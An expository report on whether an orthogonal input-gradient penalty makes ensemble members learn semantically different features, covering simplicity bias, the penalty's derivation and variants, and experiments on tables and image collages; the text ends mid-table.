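# Do orthogonal input gradients make models learn semantically different features?

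## Ensembles, input gradients and the meanings of "feature"

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task and combine their predictions by averaging or voting. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) starts from the well-known condition that an ensemble beats its members only if they make different mistakes on new data. Researchers have therefore tried many ways of making the members differ. One method penalises two models during training when small changes to the input move their outputs in the same way. This penalty pushes the models' input gradients towards being orthogonal, and researchers hope that each model will then rely on a different feature of the data.

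Some papers, such as *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021), use the penalty to train a collection of models and then pick one instead of combining them into an ensemble. This too is worthwhile only if the models have learned different things.

### Two rules that fit the same photographs

Suppose we train a classifier to recognise birds, using photographs in which every bird, and nothing else, appears against a blue sky. One model might learn to respond to the bird's shape and another to the blue. Both label every training photograph correctly, and both pass the usual check on held-out photographs from the same source, because the same pattern holds there. But they disagree about a photograph of a pigeon on a pavement. This photograph is out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning test inputs that come from a different distribution than the training inputs.

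The training set does not determine which model is right. The same pictures and labels could have come from a task about backgrounds, as Teney and colleagues point out with a similar example. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) call such a task underspecified, meaning that the dataset holds less information than a model needs to behave as its makers want. The preference for shape comes from knowledge outside the dataset, and it does not hold for every task, since colour may be the better guide for traffic signs.

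The rules that fit the training data also include many that a person would not think of. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a set of cat and dog photographs in which the top-left pixel is always red. A network could learn to tell cats from dogs, or it could learn a rule that does so when the pixel is red but gives the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules fit every training photograph. Nobody seriously expects a real network to learn the second rule. Since the training data do not exclude it, a preference in the learning procedure must do so.

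### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore the others, is the preference that matters most here. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) called a feature simple if a decision boundary (the surface in input space where a model's answer changes) needs only a few straight pieces to classify by it. They then joined two small images into one, a handwritten digit from MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR-10. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to classify the image. All four standard image networks they tested used only the digit. Randomising the photograph changed nothing, although a network given only the photographs classifies 95.4% of them correctly. The bias persisted even where it reduced accuracy. On a synthetic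 dataset, networks relied on a simple feature that allows 95% accuracy when more complex ones allowed 100%.

Retraining from another random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data, does very little to change which features it learns from images like these. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of independently trained networks still ignored the complex features. Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks from different seeds on images with four informative tiles, and even the best had an accuracy of about 50%, which is chance, on any tile other than the digit. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on the digit-and-photograph pairs. After ordinary training, swapping the digit for one of the other class made nearly all predictions wrong, while swapping the photograph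 made almost no difference.

In other settings, though, changing the seed does affect what a model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They conclude that seeds alone can lead to distinct shortcuts. The results probably differ from those on the artificial images because one cue there is so much simpler than the rest that every run finds it, whereas in ordinary photographs several cues may be about equally simple and chance can decide among them. Reseeding gives no control over which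 differences appear, and the orthogonality penalty is an attempt to gain some of that control.

More data need not help either. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule *p* has a total cost of

L(*p*) + N · D(*p*)

where L(*p*) is the number of bits it takes to write the rule down, N is the number of training examples, and D(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. With few examples the first term dominates and a crude rule wins. With many, a more accurate rule pays for its extra length. In experiments with coloured digits, networks moved from one cue to another in the order that this sum predicts. Now apply it to the birds. If shape and sky both predict the label perfectly, D is zero for both rules, and the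 shorter rule wins at every N. A million more birds against blue skies would change nothing.

Simplicity bias is not always a defect. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites a large body of work that credits it with helping networks generalise, and treats its role as varying with the kind of image task.

### Input gradients and orthogonality

The shape model and the sky model give the same answers on the training data, but we can tell them apart by comparing how their answers would change if the input changed. A model's input gradient at a given input is the vector of derivatives of its output with respect to each input value. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes as that input value increases.

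Take a toy bird classifier with two inputs: x₁ for how bird-like the shape is, and x₂ for how blue the background is. The model answers "bird" when its output is positive. All the training birds sit at (1, 1) and all the other objects at (−1, −1). Each of these four models classifies them perfectly:

| Model | Output | Input gradient | Bird in the sky (1, 1) | Bird in the street (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
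| Shape | 2x₁ | (2, 0) | 2, bird | 2, bird |
| Sky | 3x₂ | (0, 3) | 3, bird | −3, not a bird |
| Mixture A | 3x₁ + 4x₂ | (3, 4) | 7, bird | −1, not a bird |
| Mixture B | 4x₁ − 3x₂ | (4, −3) | 1, bird | 7, bird |

The dot product of two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the shape model and mixture A it is 2·3 + 0·4 = 6. Longer vectors give bigger dot products, so it is often more useful to divide by the two lengths, here 2 and 5. The result, 0.6, is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, −1 when they point in opposite ways, and 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal.

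The shape and sky gradients are orthogonal, since 2·0 + 0·3 = 0. This case, in which each model uses a different feature, motivates the penalty. But the two mixtures are also orthogonal, since 3·4 + 4·(−3) = 0, and each depends on both the shape and the sky. They disagree about the bird in the street, but orthogonality has not divided the features between them.

These toy models are linear, so their gradients are the same everywhere, but a neural network's gradient changes from one input to the next. In the red-pixel example, let c be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let p be 1 for a red corner and −1 for a yellow one. The sensible rule outputs c and has gradient (1, 0), while the odd rule outputs c·p and has gradient (p, c). On a cat with a red corner, the odd rule's gradient is (1, 1), and its cosine with the sensible rule's is about 0.71. With a yellow corner, the gradient is (−1, 1)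 and the cosine is about −0.71. No training image has a yellow corner, so measuring at the training inputs would give only the positive cosine.

Real images also have far more than two inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, and nearly every combination of values looks like static. Natural images occupy only a small part of the input space, of much lower dimension, which researchers call the data manifold. It is like a sheet of paper hanging in a room, where a point that stays on the sheet can move in only two dimensions although the room has three.

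### Three things called a feature

So far this report has used "feature" to mean whatever a model relies on, and much of the literature is hardly more precise. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) complain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the notion is vague and lacks a rigorous definition. Researchers use the word in at least three ways.

An input feature is a pixel or block of pixels in the raw input, or a direction in input space, meaning a weighted combination of pixels. Shah and colleagues use the word this way, calling each coordinate or block of their data a feature. Morwani and colleagues generalise the idea to a small set of directions, and define simplicity bias as a network's dependence on those directions when the others would also have allowed accurate classification. Input gradients are vectors in the same space, so orthogonality between them is a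 fact about input features.

A semantic feature is a property of the input that a person can name and that can change while other such properties stay fixed. The shape of a bird and the colour of the sky are semantic features. They seldom match any fixed set of pixels, because the pixel that shows a beak in one photograph may show a cloud in the next. Aaronson and colleagues make the related point that input coordinates may be arbitrary and need not represent distinct concepts. Artificial images such as the digit-and-photograph pairs give each nameable thing its own block of pixels, which makes them useful for experiments but easier than the real problem.

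An internal feature is a unit or direction inside a network. As an image passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction. If the activations extend far along it, the network is representing the input as strongly furry. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) and treat whether it means anything to a person as a separate question that needs evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the word only for representations that correspond to a human-interpretable concept. The first definition is safer here, because the second would assume what this report is investigating, that models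 with different internal features also differ in the concepts they represent.

The correspondence between internal features and human concepts must be shown. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats it as an open question and cites a two-part test from Freiesleben: the part of the model must become active when the input contains the concept, and manipulating that part must change the role the concept plays in the prediction.

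### From orthogonal gradients to different content

The central question is then whether orthogonal directions, either in the input or inside a network, produce different semantic features. Some methods use internal directions. For example, Teney and colleagues can take gradients with respect to the output of a shared network instead of the pixels. The question matters for detecting models that have learned an unintended rule, because a second model can reveal this only if it has learned a different rule.

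The mixtures in the table show that models with orthogonal gradients can share semantic features. Models that use different semantic features can also have gradients that are not orthogonal. Suppose x₁ is shape plus sky, and x₂ is sky alone. A model that responds only to shape must compute x₁ − x₂, with gradient (1, −1), while one that responds only to sky computes x₂, with gradient (0, 1). These models share no semantic feature, but the cosine between their gradients is about −0.71, so a penalty on the squared cosine would push them away from separating shape and sky. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) similarly proves that when data is generated from two independent hidden factors, the ideal classifiers for those factors have gradients whose average dot product is not zero, unless their decision boundaries are orthogonal.

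To get from a low penalty to the conclusion that two models use different semantic features, one has to accept a chain of claims:

1. The models' gradients are orthogonal at the training inputs. This is the only thing the penalty measures directly.
2. The models therefore respond differently across a region around those inputs. The red-pixel rule is a reason for caution, since its gradient swings by a right angle when one pixel changes.
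3. They therefore respond differently on natural data. They may not: gradients can differ only in directions that lead off the data manifold, and then, as Teney and colleagues note in their 2022 paper, the models could give identical predictions on every natural input.
4. The difference is therefore one of nameable content. Mixtures A and B disagree about a perfectly natural photograph, and each still depends on both the bird and the sky.

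## What the orthogonality penalty guarantees

*Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2018) introduced the penalty that several later papers use or modify. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, by Ross and colleagues, then derived it from a geometric condition. The derivation shows what a low penalty implies about two models and which approximations that implication needs.

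### From an unchanged output to a squared cosine

Take two models, f and g, that each output the log-odds of a class, a number that is positive when the model gives the class a probability above one half. Around an input x, find the point within a small distance ε where g is greatest, and call it x_g. Ross and colleagues say that the models generalise maximally differently at x if moving from x to x_g leaves f unchanged, however small ε is. They call such models locally independent at x. The average squared change in f measures how far two models are from this condition:

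IndepErr(f, g) = E[(f(x_g) − f(x))²]

Finding x_g exactly would take a separate search at every input and every training step. Two approximations avoid this:

1. Over a small enough distance, g is nearly linear, so the quickest way to raise it is to follow its gradient. This gives x_g ≈ x + ε∇g(x).
2. If f is also smooth, a first-order Taylor expansion gives f(x + ε∇g(x)) ≈ f(x) + ε∇f(x)·∇g(x), with an error of order ε².

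So f changes by about ε times the dot product of the two gradients. Ross and colleagues found it helpful to use the cosine instead. Squaring the cosine makes a fall in f count as much as a rise. The full training objective is

Σₘ (prediction loss of model m) + λ · Σₗ≠ₘ E[cos²(∇fₗ(x), ∇fₘ(x))]

where λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the average runs over the training inputs.

The toy bird classifiers show that two models can meet the condition while using the same inputs. Mixture A outputs 3x₁ + 4x₂ and mixture B outputs 4x₁ − 3x₂. A step of length 0.1 along A's gradient moves the bird from (1, 1) to (1.06, 1.08). This raises A's output from 7 to 7.5 and leaves B's at exactly 1. B responds to both changes, but the shape adds 0.24 and the sky subtracts 0.24. An unchanged output can therefore mean either that a model ignores the inputs that changed or that its responses to them cancel out,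 and the penalty is the same in both cases.

Whether two models' gradients are orthogonal can also depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose we measure blueness in units twice as large, so that every value of x₂ halves. To make the same predictions as before, A must compute 3x₁ + 8x₂ and B must compute 4x₁ − 6x₂. The cosine between their gradients changes from 0 to about −0.58. The shape and sky models stay orthogonal however the inputs are rescaled, because they have no input in common. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is sensitive to scaling and advise standardising the inputs first. Standardising is a convention for choosing the units, and whether models with shared inputs are orthogonal still depends on that choice.

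### Independence under small random changes

There is also a statistical route to the same penalty. Add a little Gaussian noise to every input value, independently and with the same variance σ². To first order, f changes by the dot product of its gradient with the noise, and so does g. The covariance of the two changes is σ²∇f·∇g, and their standard deviations are σ‖∇f‖ and σ‖∇g‖. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations removes σ and leaves

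correlation of the changes = cos(∇f, ∇g)

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, prove this line by line. They also derive the mutual information between the changes, meaning how much one of them reveals about the other:

I = −½ ln(1 − cos²(∇f, ∇g))

At a cosine of 0.9, this comes to about 0.83 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It falls to about 0.14 nats at a cosine of 0.5 and about 0.005 at 0.1. Reducing the cosine from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore removes more than four fifths of the shared information, while the gradients are still well short of a right angle. At a cosine of exactly 1, the formula gives infinity because each change determines the other.

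Zero correlation implies independence here only because the linearised changes are jointly Gaussian. Mucsányi and colleagues note that this implication does not hold for random variables in general. For example, let f = x₁ and g = x₁² + x₂. At the origin their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the penalty is zero. But unless the noise is very small, a large change in f in either direction makes an increase in g noticeably more likely. This dependence fades only as the noise shrinks, because the squared term shrinks faster than the linear terms.

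The guarantee therefore holds at one input at a time, for infinitesimal changes of equal size in every direction. Natural data never vary in many of those directions, so Ross and colleagues suggest projecting the gradients onto the data manifold when this matters.

Two functions can have orthogonal gradients at every possible input without being independent over the whole input space, a stronger property that the 2018 paper calls global independence. For example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have orthogonal gradients everywhere. But if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, a sum close to 2 means that both inputs are close to 1, so the difference is close to 0. *Predicting is not Understanding*, by Teney and colleagues, uses the same term for a weaker property, calling models "globally independent" on a dataset if every pair is locally independent at each of its points.

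### Variants of the penalty

Papers differ in the quantity they minimise to misalign gradients. The squared cosine penalises opposed gradients as much as aligned ones and does not depend on the gradients' lengths.

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues penalise the dot product of the gradients of each model's highest class score, summed over all pairs of models and training inputs. The dot product is not squared, so the sum can be negative, and training favours gradients that point in opposite directions. Shortening the gradients can also reduce the sum, because they are not normalised. Teney and colleagues found that shorter gradients account for some of the benefit but not all of it.

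Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, compare gradients of the training loss instead of the output. They want ensembles whose members an attacker cannot all fool with the same altered image. Their penalty is

log Σₐ﹤ᵦ exp(cos(∇Jₐ, ∇Jᵦ))

where Jₐ is the loss of model a. This is a smooth approximation to the largest cosine among the pairs. For two models it is simply the cosine, and the ideal that Kariyappa and Qureshi state is −1, which means opposed gradients and not orthogonal ones. In a larger group the members cannot all oppose one another. The lowest possible value of the largest cosine among N vectors is −1/(N − 1), or −0.25 for the five-model ensembles in their experiments, so the optimum moves towards a right angle as the group grows.

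With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the cosine between two models' input gradients is the same for loss gradients and output gradients. The loss gradient is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by (p − y), where p is the predicted probability and y is the label, 0 or 1. This factor has the same sign for every model at a given input, so it doesn't change the cosine. With more classes, the loss gradient combines the gradients of several scores, and the cosines can differ.

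The table shows the three penalties for the shape model, whose gradient is (2, 0), when it is paired with each of three possible partners. All three partners classify the toy training data correctly.

| Partner | Gradient | Squared cosine | Dot product | Cosine of loss gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky, 3x₂ | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture A, 3x₁ + 4x₂ | (3, 4) | 0.36 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Reversed shape, 3x₂ − x₁ | (−1, 3) | 0.10 | −2 | −0.32 |

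The reversed-shape model treats a bird-like shape as evidence against a bird, but it still classifies the training photographs correctly because the evidence from the sky outweighs the evidence from shape. The squared cosine is lowest for the sky model, but the two signed penalties are lowest for the reversed-shape model, which still depends on shape.

The experimental evidence is mixed on whether this makes the squared version work better. Teney and colleagues write in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that "the square did not work at all", but they list it with the absolute value and the positive part as an operation on the gradients themselves, so the remark may not apply to squaring the dot product or the cosine. They separately tried cosine distances, which did no better than the dot product, and gradients of the classification loss, which did worse.

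In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues returned to the squared cosine and compared it with the dot product on their collages, which are images with four informative tiles. They trained a group of models and, for each tile, reported the accuracy of the model that did best on the test data. With eight models and no other constraint, the four accuracies averaged 63.0% with the squared cosine, 64.2% with the dot product and 62.5% with no penalty. Larger groups did better. The squared cosine reached 71.9% with 1,024 models, and the dot product reached 79.2% with only 128. These comparisons seem to depend heavily on the set-up, since eight models with the dot product had averaged 73.7% in the earlier paper.

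### Why accurate models can be independent only locally

Across a whole dataset, two accurate models cannot be independent, because the outputs of both must follow the label. The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* proves the relevant bound. If two models' outputs correlate with the label at a and b, they correlate with each other at no less than

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

When both correlations equal ρ, this minimum becomes 2ρ² − 1. With outputs scaled to unit variance, each output is the sum of a part that follows the label and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The label parts contribute ρ² to the correlation between the models. The remainders can subtract at most 1 − ρ², which happens only when they are exact opposites. For ρ = 0.9, the minimum is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62, and the correlation is 0.81 if the remainders are uncorrelated with each other. The minimum is positive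 whenever ρ exceeds about 0.71.

Older methods that train models to disagree on the training data can make them less accurate. Ross and colleagues tested one of these methods, negative correlation learning, on two-dimensional data. At low penalty weights both models learned the same decision boundary, and at high weights one of them did no better than random guessing. To get two different and reasonably accurate models, they had to search for a weight in between. On a medical dataset, raising the weight eventually produced pairs in which one model always predicted survival and the other always predicted death.

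Orthogonal gradients avoid the conflict because the penalty replaces the data's variation with artificial noise. For two linear models, the covariance of their outputs over the dataset is ∇fᵀ Σ ∇g, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The penalty is approximately the same expression with Σ replaced by σ² times the identity matrix, which is the covariance matrix of uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. In the toy training photographs, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the outputs of the shape and sky models correlate perfectly even though their gradients are orthogonal.

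If the real inputs varied separately and equally, the two expressions would agree. Linear models with orthogonal gradients would then have uncorrelated outputs, and by the bound they could not both correlate with the label at more than about 0.71. Linear models that are both accurate and locally independent therefore need redundant inputs, meaning several inputs or combinations of inputs that carry the same information about the label. Nonlinear models also need some redundancy. Ross and colleagues point out that a dataset supports only one model if it completely determines the decision boundary. D inputs allow at most D locally independent models, because a D-dimensional space has at most D mutually orthogonal directions.

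If one trains more models than the data can support, some must either lose accuracy or share a gradient direction with the others. The 2018 experiments suggest that they usually lose accuracy, since the surplus models fit the training data badly instead of sharing a direction.

### Experiments with known rules

Ross and colleagues (2018) tested the penalty on three two-dimensional datasets. For each, they chose a pair of rules and kept only points on which both gave the same answer, so either rule alone could classify them. The first pair was x₁ and x₂. The second was the same pair rotated by 60 degrees, so each rule combined both inputs. The third was 2x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂², which have curved boundaries and orthogonal gradients everywhere. An ordinary network learned a blend of the two rules each time. Two networks trained together with the penalty recovered the separate rules fairly well.

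Orthogonality alone would have allowed mixtures such as A and B, but the first dataset yielded x₁ and x₂ because its training points filled two whole quadrants, the one where both inputs are positive and the one where both are negative. A linear rule that is correct throughout those quadrants cannot have a negative weight. Mixture B, for instance, outputs −2 at (1, 2), which is wrong. Two vectors without negative entries can be orthogonal only if no input has a positive weight in both, so the two models must use different inputs. In the bird example, all the training data sat at two points, which the mixtures could also classify correctly. Whether a zero penalty separates the named inputs therefore depends on which combinations of values the training data cover.

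On the rotated and curved datasets, training with the penalty recovered whichever orthogonal rules fitted the data, including rules that used both inputs. This confirms that the penalty has no special connection to named inputs.

A larger test had eight inputs and four rules, each using its own pair of inputs. A decision tree fitted all the training points but scored only 54% to 77% when tested against each rule separately, and logistic regression scored 49% to 75%. With the penalty, four neural networks each learned something very close to one of the rules.

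The last experiment used small pictures of simple shapes, in which size, horizontal position and vertical position all predicted the label. Another network had learned to compress the pictures, and Ross and colleagues applied the penalty to its compressed descriptions. Two of the three models each relied almost entirely on one position coordinate. The third relied mainly on size, but separated it less cleanly because the compressed descriptions mixed size with position.

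These demonstrations had favorable conditions. The researchers knew how many rules there were, and every rule could classify the training data perfectly. They had also chosen rules whose gradients were already orthogonal or nearly orthogonal.

### Tables of named measurements

The most favourable results on real data come from tables, where each column is a named quantity. Ross and colleagues trained ensembles of 2 to 13 small networks on five standard classification datasets with standardised inputs. They evaluated each dataset with a random split and with an extrapolation split, in which they trained on the half of the examples closest to the average and tested on examples from the outer half.

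They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table compares ensembles that differ only in their random starting weights with ensembles trained under the penalty. The last column gives the average correlation between the members' errors on the extrapolation split.

| Dataset | AUC, random split | AUC, extrapolation split | Error correlation, extrapolation split |
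|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.87 → 0.96 | 1.0 → 0.2 |
| Mushroom | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.9 → 0.3 |
| Electricity | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.86 → 0.87 | 1.0 → 0.4 |
| SPECTF | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 1.0 → 0.4 |
| Sonar | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 1.0 → 0.5 |

The gain on ionosphere is large, and the best competing method reached only 0.90. The error correlation fell on all five datasets, but the AUC rose by more than 0.01 on only two. On sonar, the models became much less alike, but the ensemble did not improve. The penalty seems to make models behave differently quite reliably on such data, but how much this helps depends on the dataset. Part of the effect may come from how similar the models were to start with, since the gradients of ordinary ensembles were almost parallel on these datasets.

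For the extrapolation results, Ross and colleagues chose the penalty weight and the ensemble size on validation examples that also came from the outer half. They treated the competing methods the same way, so the comparison is fair, but someone facing an unknown shift would not have such examples to tune on.

An AUC also doesn't show which inputs a model uses. Their study of deaths in intensive care gives better evidence of that. They predicted whether patients would die in hospital from laboratory tests, vital signs and basic demographic data, using about 1.05 million patient visits. With only 1,000 visits for training, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.711, compared with 0.697 for the next best method. It brought no gain with the full data, where both kinds of ensemble scored 0.750. Validation on the full data consistently selected the smallest penalty weight available, as one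 would expect if a million visits left little ambiguity for the extra models to explore.

The models could have achieved the gain with 1,000 visits without each finding a distinct medical sign. When Ross and colleagues averaged the gradients of the penalised models, the result resembled the gradients of a model trained on the full dataset, which they suggest may explain the better performance. If so, the individual models may have erred in different directions around roughly the right answer, so that averaging cancelled some of the errors.

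Two intensive-care clinicians then looked at how each model's prediction responded to each measurement. Ordinary models associated a higher risk of death with greater age and with more urea nitrogen in the blood, a sign of kidney failure. They also associated a somewhat lower risk with high creatinine, which confused the clinicians because high creatinine is another sign of kidney failure.

Such a model can arise when standardised urea nitrogen (u) and creatinine (c) are equal in most patients. The scores 2u, 2c and 3u − c are then equal too, so avoiding the negative weight on creatinine would not improve accuracy for those patients. When Ross and colleagues trained two models with the penalty, creatinine regained its positive association with death in one of them, and the models roughly divided the other main measurements between them. The clinicians found each model more sensible on its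 own, and comparing the two exposed the overlap between creatinine, urea nitrogen and urine output.

This is the closest the tabular experiments come to showing that orthogonal gradients separate features a person can name. The evidence is a conversation with two clinicians about plots of gradients. The penalty acts on those same gradients, so some difference between the plots is a direct result of training. Whether the models learned different features also depends on what counts as a feature. A model that relies on creatinine and one that relies on urea nitrogen use different columns of the table, but a doctor reads both substances as signs of failing kidneys, and in that sense the two models have learned the same thing from different measurements.

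## How to test whether two models use different features

Whether two models use different features depends on what counts as a feature, as the example of creatinine and urea nitrogen showed, so anyone comparing models must first name the properties of interest. The most direct method is then an intervention test, which involves changing or randomising one property at a time to see which models' predictions depend on it.

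### A definition by intervention

Let P and Q be two named properties of the input. Models A and B are semantically different with respect to P and Q if

1. changing P alone changes A's output but not B's, and
2. changing Q alone changes B's output but not A's.

Model outputs rarely stay exactly constant, so in practice we average the size of the change over many inputs. The result also depends on which properties we choose. If P is the creatinine reading and Q is the urea reading, a model that uses only creatinine and one that uses only urea meet the definition of using different features. But if we change kidney health instead, both readings change, and so do both outputs.

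Editing a single property of a photograph is hard, so researchers often use an easier version of the test. They build a test set in which one property still predicts the label and the others take random values. A model that beats chance on this set must be using the predictive property. The table shows the results of both versions for the toy bird classifiers. Changes in output are measured from the bird in the sky, at (1, 1).

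| Model | Change in output when the shape flips | Change in output when the sky flips | Accuracy when only shape predicts | Accuracy when only sky predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, 2x₁ | −4 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Sky, 3x₂ | 0 | −6 | 50% | 100% |
| Mixture A, 3x₁ + 4x₂ | −6 | −8 | 50% | 100% |
| Mixture B, 4x₁ − 3x₂ | −8 | +6 | 100% | 50% |

The shape and sky models meet the definition. The mixtures do not, because each one's output changes with both properties. Mixture A still has the same accuracies as the sky model. It gives the sky slightly more weight than the shape, so the sky determines its answer whenever the two conflict. The accuracy version of the test shows which property decides these conflicts, but it can miss a weaker dependence on the other property. This limitation matters less with real images, where the strength of each cue varies and a weaker cue sometimes changes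 the answer.

### Different properties with overlapping gradients

Under this definition, models can also use different features without having orthogonal gradients. Take an image of two pixels, x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right. Model A measures brightness, x₁ + x₂, and model B measures the left pixel's value, x₁. Raising x₂ changes only A's output, because the left pixel stays the same. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount changes only B's output, because the brightness stays the same. The models are semantically different, but their gradients, (1, 1) and (1, 0), have a squared cosine of 0.5 rather than 0.

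The penalty can even favour a model that has learned nothing new. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* constructs an example with two hidden factors, where an existing classifier uses the first. Two candidates for a second classifier are equally accurate, but one uses only the second factor and the other reuses part of the first. With the paper's chosen numbers, the squared cosine with the existing classifier is about 0.06 for the candidate that uses the new factor and exactly 0 for the one that reuses the old factor.

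That paper also defines difference without using gradients. It calls two factors orthogonal if they are statistically independent given the label and together determine the input. But many pairs of factors can satisfy this definition for the same data, so it does not identify the ones a person would name.

### The collages

The collages are a dataset that Teney and colleagues built for *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, and they make intervention tests easy. Each collage is a greyscale image made of four tiles:

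- a handwritten digit from MNIST, either 0 or 1
- a photographed house number from SVHN, either 0 or 1
- a piece of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, either a pullover or a coat
- a vehicle from CIFAR-10, either a car or a truck

In the 51,200 training collages, all four tiles agree with the label, so any one of them is enough to predict it. Each of the four test sets has 10,240 collages in which one tile still agrees with the label and the other three each show one of their two classes at random.

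The models were small networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, applied directly to shrunken images. To measure how accurately such a network can classify each tile, Teney and colleagues also trained networks on collages in which only that tile was informative. These networks reached 99.7% accuracy on MNIST but only 68.7% on CIFAR-10. Their average over the four tiles, 83.9%, is the upper bound for the experiment.

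The main score averages the best model's accuracy on each of the four test sets. Models that read the digit perfectly and ignore everything else would score (100 + 50 + 50 + 50)/4 = 62.5%. The 32 ordinary models, which read only the digit, scored 62.7%. Dropout, a method that randomly hides parts of the input during training, raised this to 65.3%, and three other standard regularisers made no difference. With the penalty, 32 models scored 76.9% and 96 models scored 78.5%, which are about two thirds and three quarters of the way from 62.5% to the upper bound.

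The average does not reveal whether each model used one tile or several. For that, Teney and colleagues took the four best models from groups of 32 and tested each of them on all four tiles:

| Model that did best on | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 49.8% |
| SVHN | 51.0% | 79.3% | 52.2% | 51.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50.6% | 50.4% | 69.0% | 52.6% |
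| CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 50.3% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

They conclude that the models' features do not overlap. This is nearly right for the first three models, but the model that did best on the vehicles also got 56.1% on the clothing, so it used both. A network trained on data where only the vehicles were informative got 50.2% on the clothing, so the overlap does not come from a resemblance between coats and trucks.

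Picking the best of 32 models on the test data inflates the scores only slightly here. With 10,240 test images, the accuracy of a model that guesses has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so the best of 32 such models would get about 51%, far below the 59.6% on vehicles. The penalty therefore did produce models that use tiles ordinary training ignores.

### How far the collage result reaches

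Each tile occupies its own block of pixels, in the same place in every collage. A model that uses only the house number has a gradient of zero outside that block, so its gradient is orthogonal to that of a model that uses only the vehicle. The collages are designed so that using different pixels almost always means using different content. A common intuition about the penalty relies on the same link between pixels and content. Mucsányi and colleagues explain that if one model uses the background, an orthogonal gradient will make the other rely more on the foreground. This works if the foreground and background are in different places.

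On the collages, models that used different pixels did not always use different tiles. Teney and colleagues first trained their models one after another, penalising each new model for resembling earlier ones. Each new model used another pixel of the MNIST digit, and none moved to another tile, even after a very large number of models. The results above came only from training all the models at the same time. Both methods were meant to make the gradients orthogonal, so success must depend partly on how training searches for a solution. When a reviewer asked whether each model might be a mixture of simple and complex patterns, Teney and colleagues replied that "no semantically or causally-meaningful disentanglement can be guaranteed".

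The experiments above used the ordered version of the collages. The dataset also has a shuffled version, where the order of the tiles changes from one collage to the next, so a fixed block of pixels doesn't correspond to one kind of content. This would make the shuffled version a harder and more informative test.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (*Agree to Disagree*, 2022) independently tested the penalty on a similar dataset and got worse results. Their images had a 0 or 1 in the top half and a 7 or 9 in the bottom half, with both halves predicting the label. They trained only two models at a time, with five random seeds. When they tuned the penalty to keep accuracy on ordinary images close to 100%, neither model became much better at recognizing the bottom digit. When they allowed accuracy to fall, neither model recognized the digit in either half particularly well. They suspect that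 gradients can be orthogonal in many ways "while still encoding identical information", and that more models might have helped. This fits the collage results, where larger groups of models generally did better.

### When properties share pixels

Most properties of natural images do not have their own pixels. The shape of a cat and the texture of its fur are in the same place, and so are the shape and the colour of a digit. A small example shows what this does to the penalty. Suppose an image contains a single dot, which is red or green and on the left or the right. Four inputs describe it: red-left, red-right, green-left and green-right. One of them is 1 and the others are 0. In training, every positive example is a red dot on the left and every negative example is a green dot on the right. These four models all classify the training data correctly:

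| Model | Gradient | Red, left | Green, left | Red, right | Green, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Colour | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
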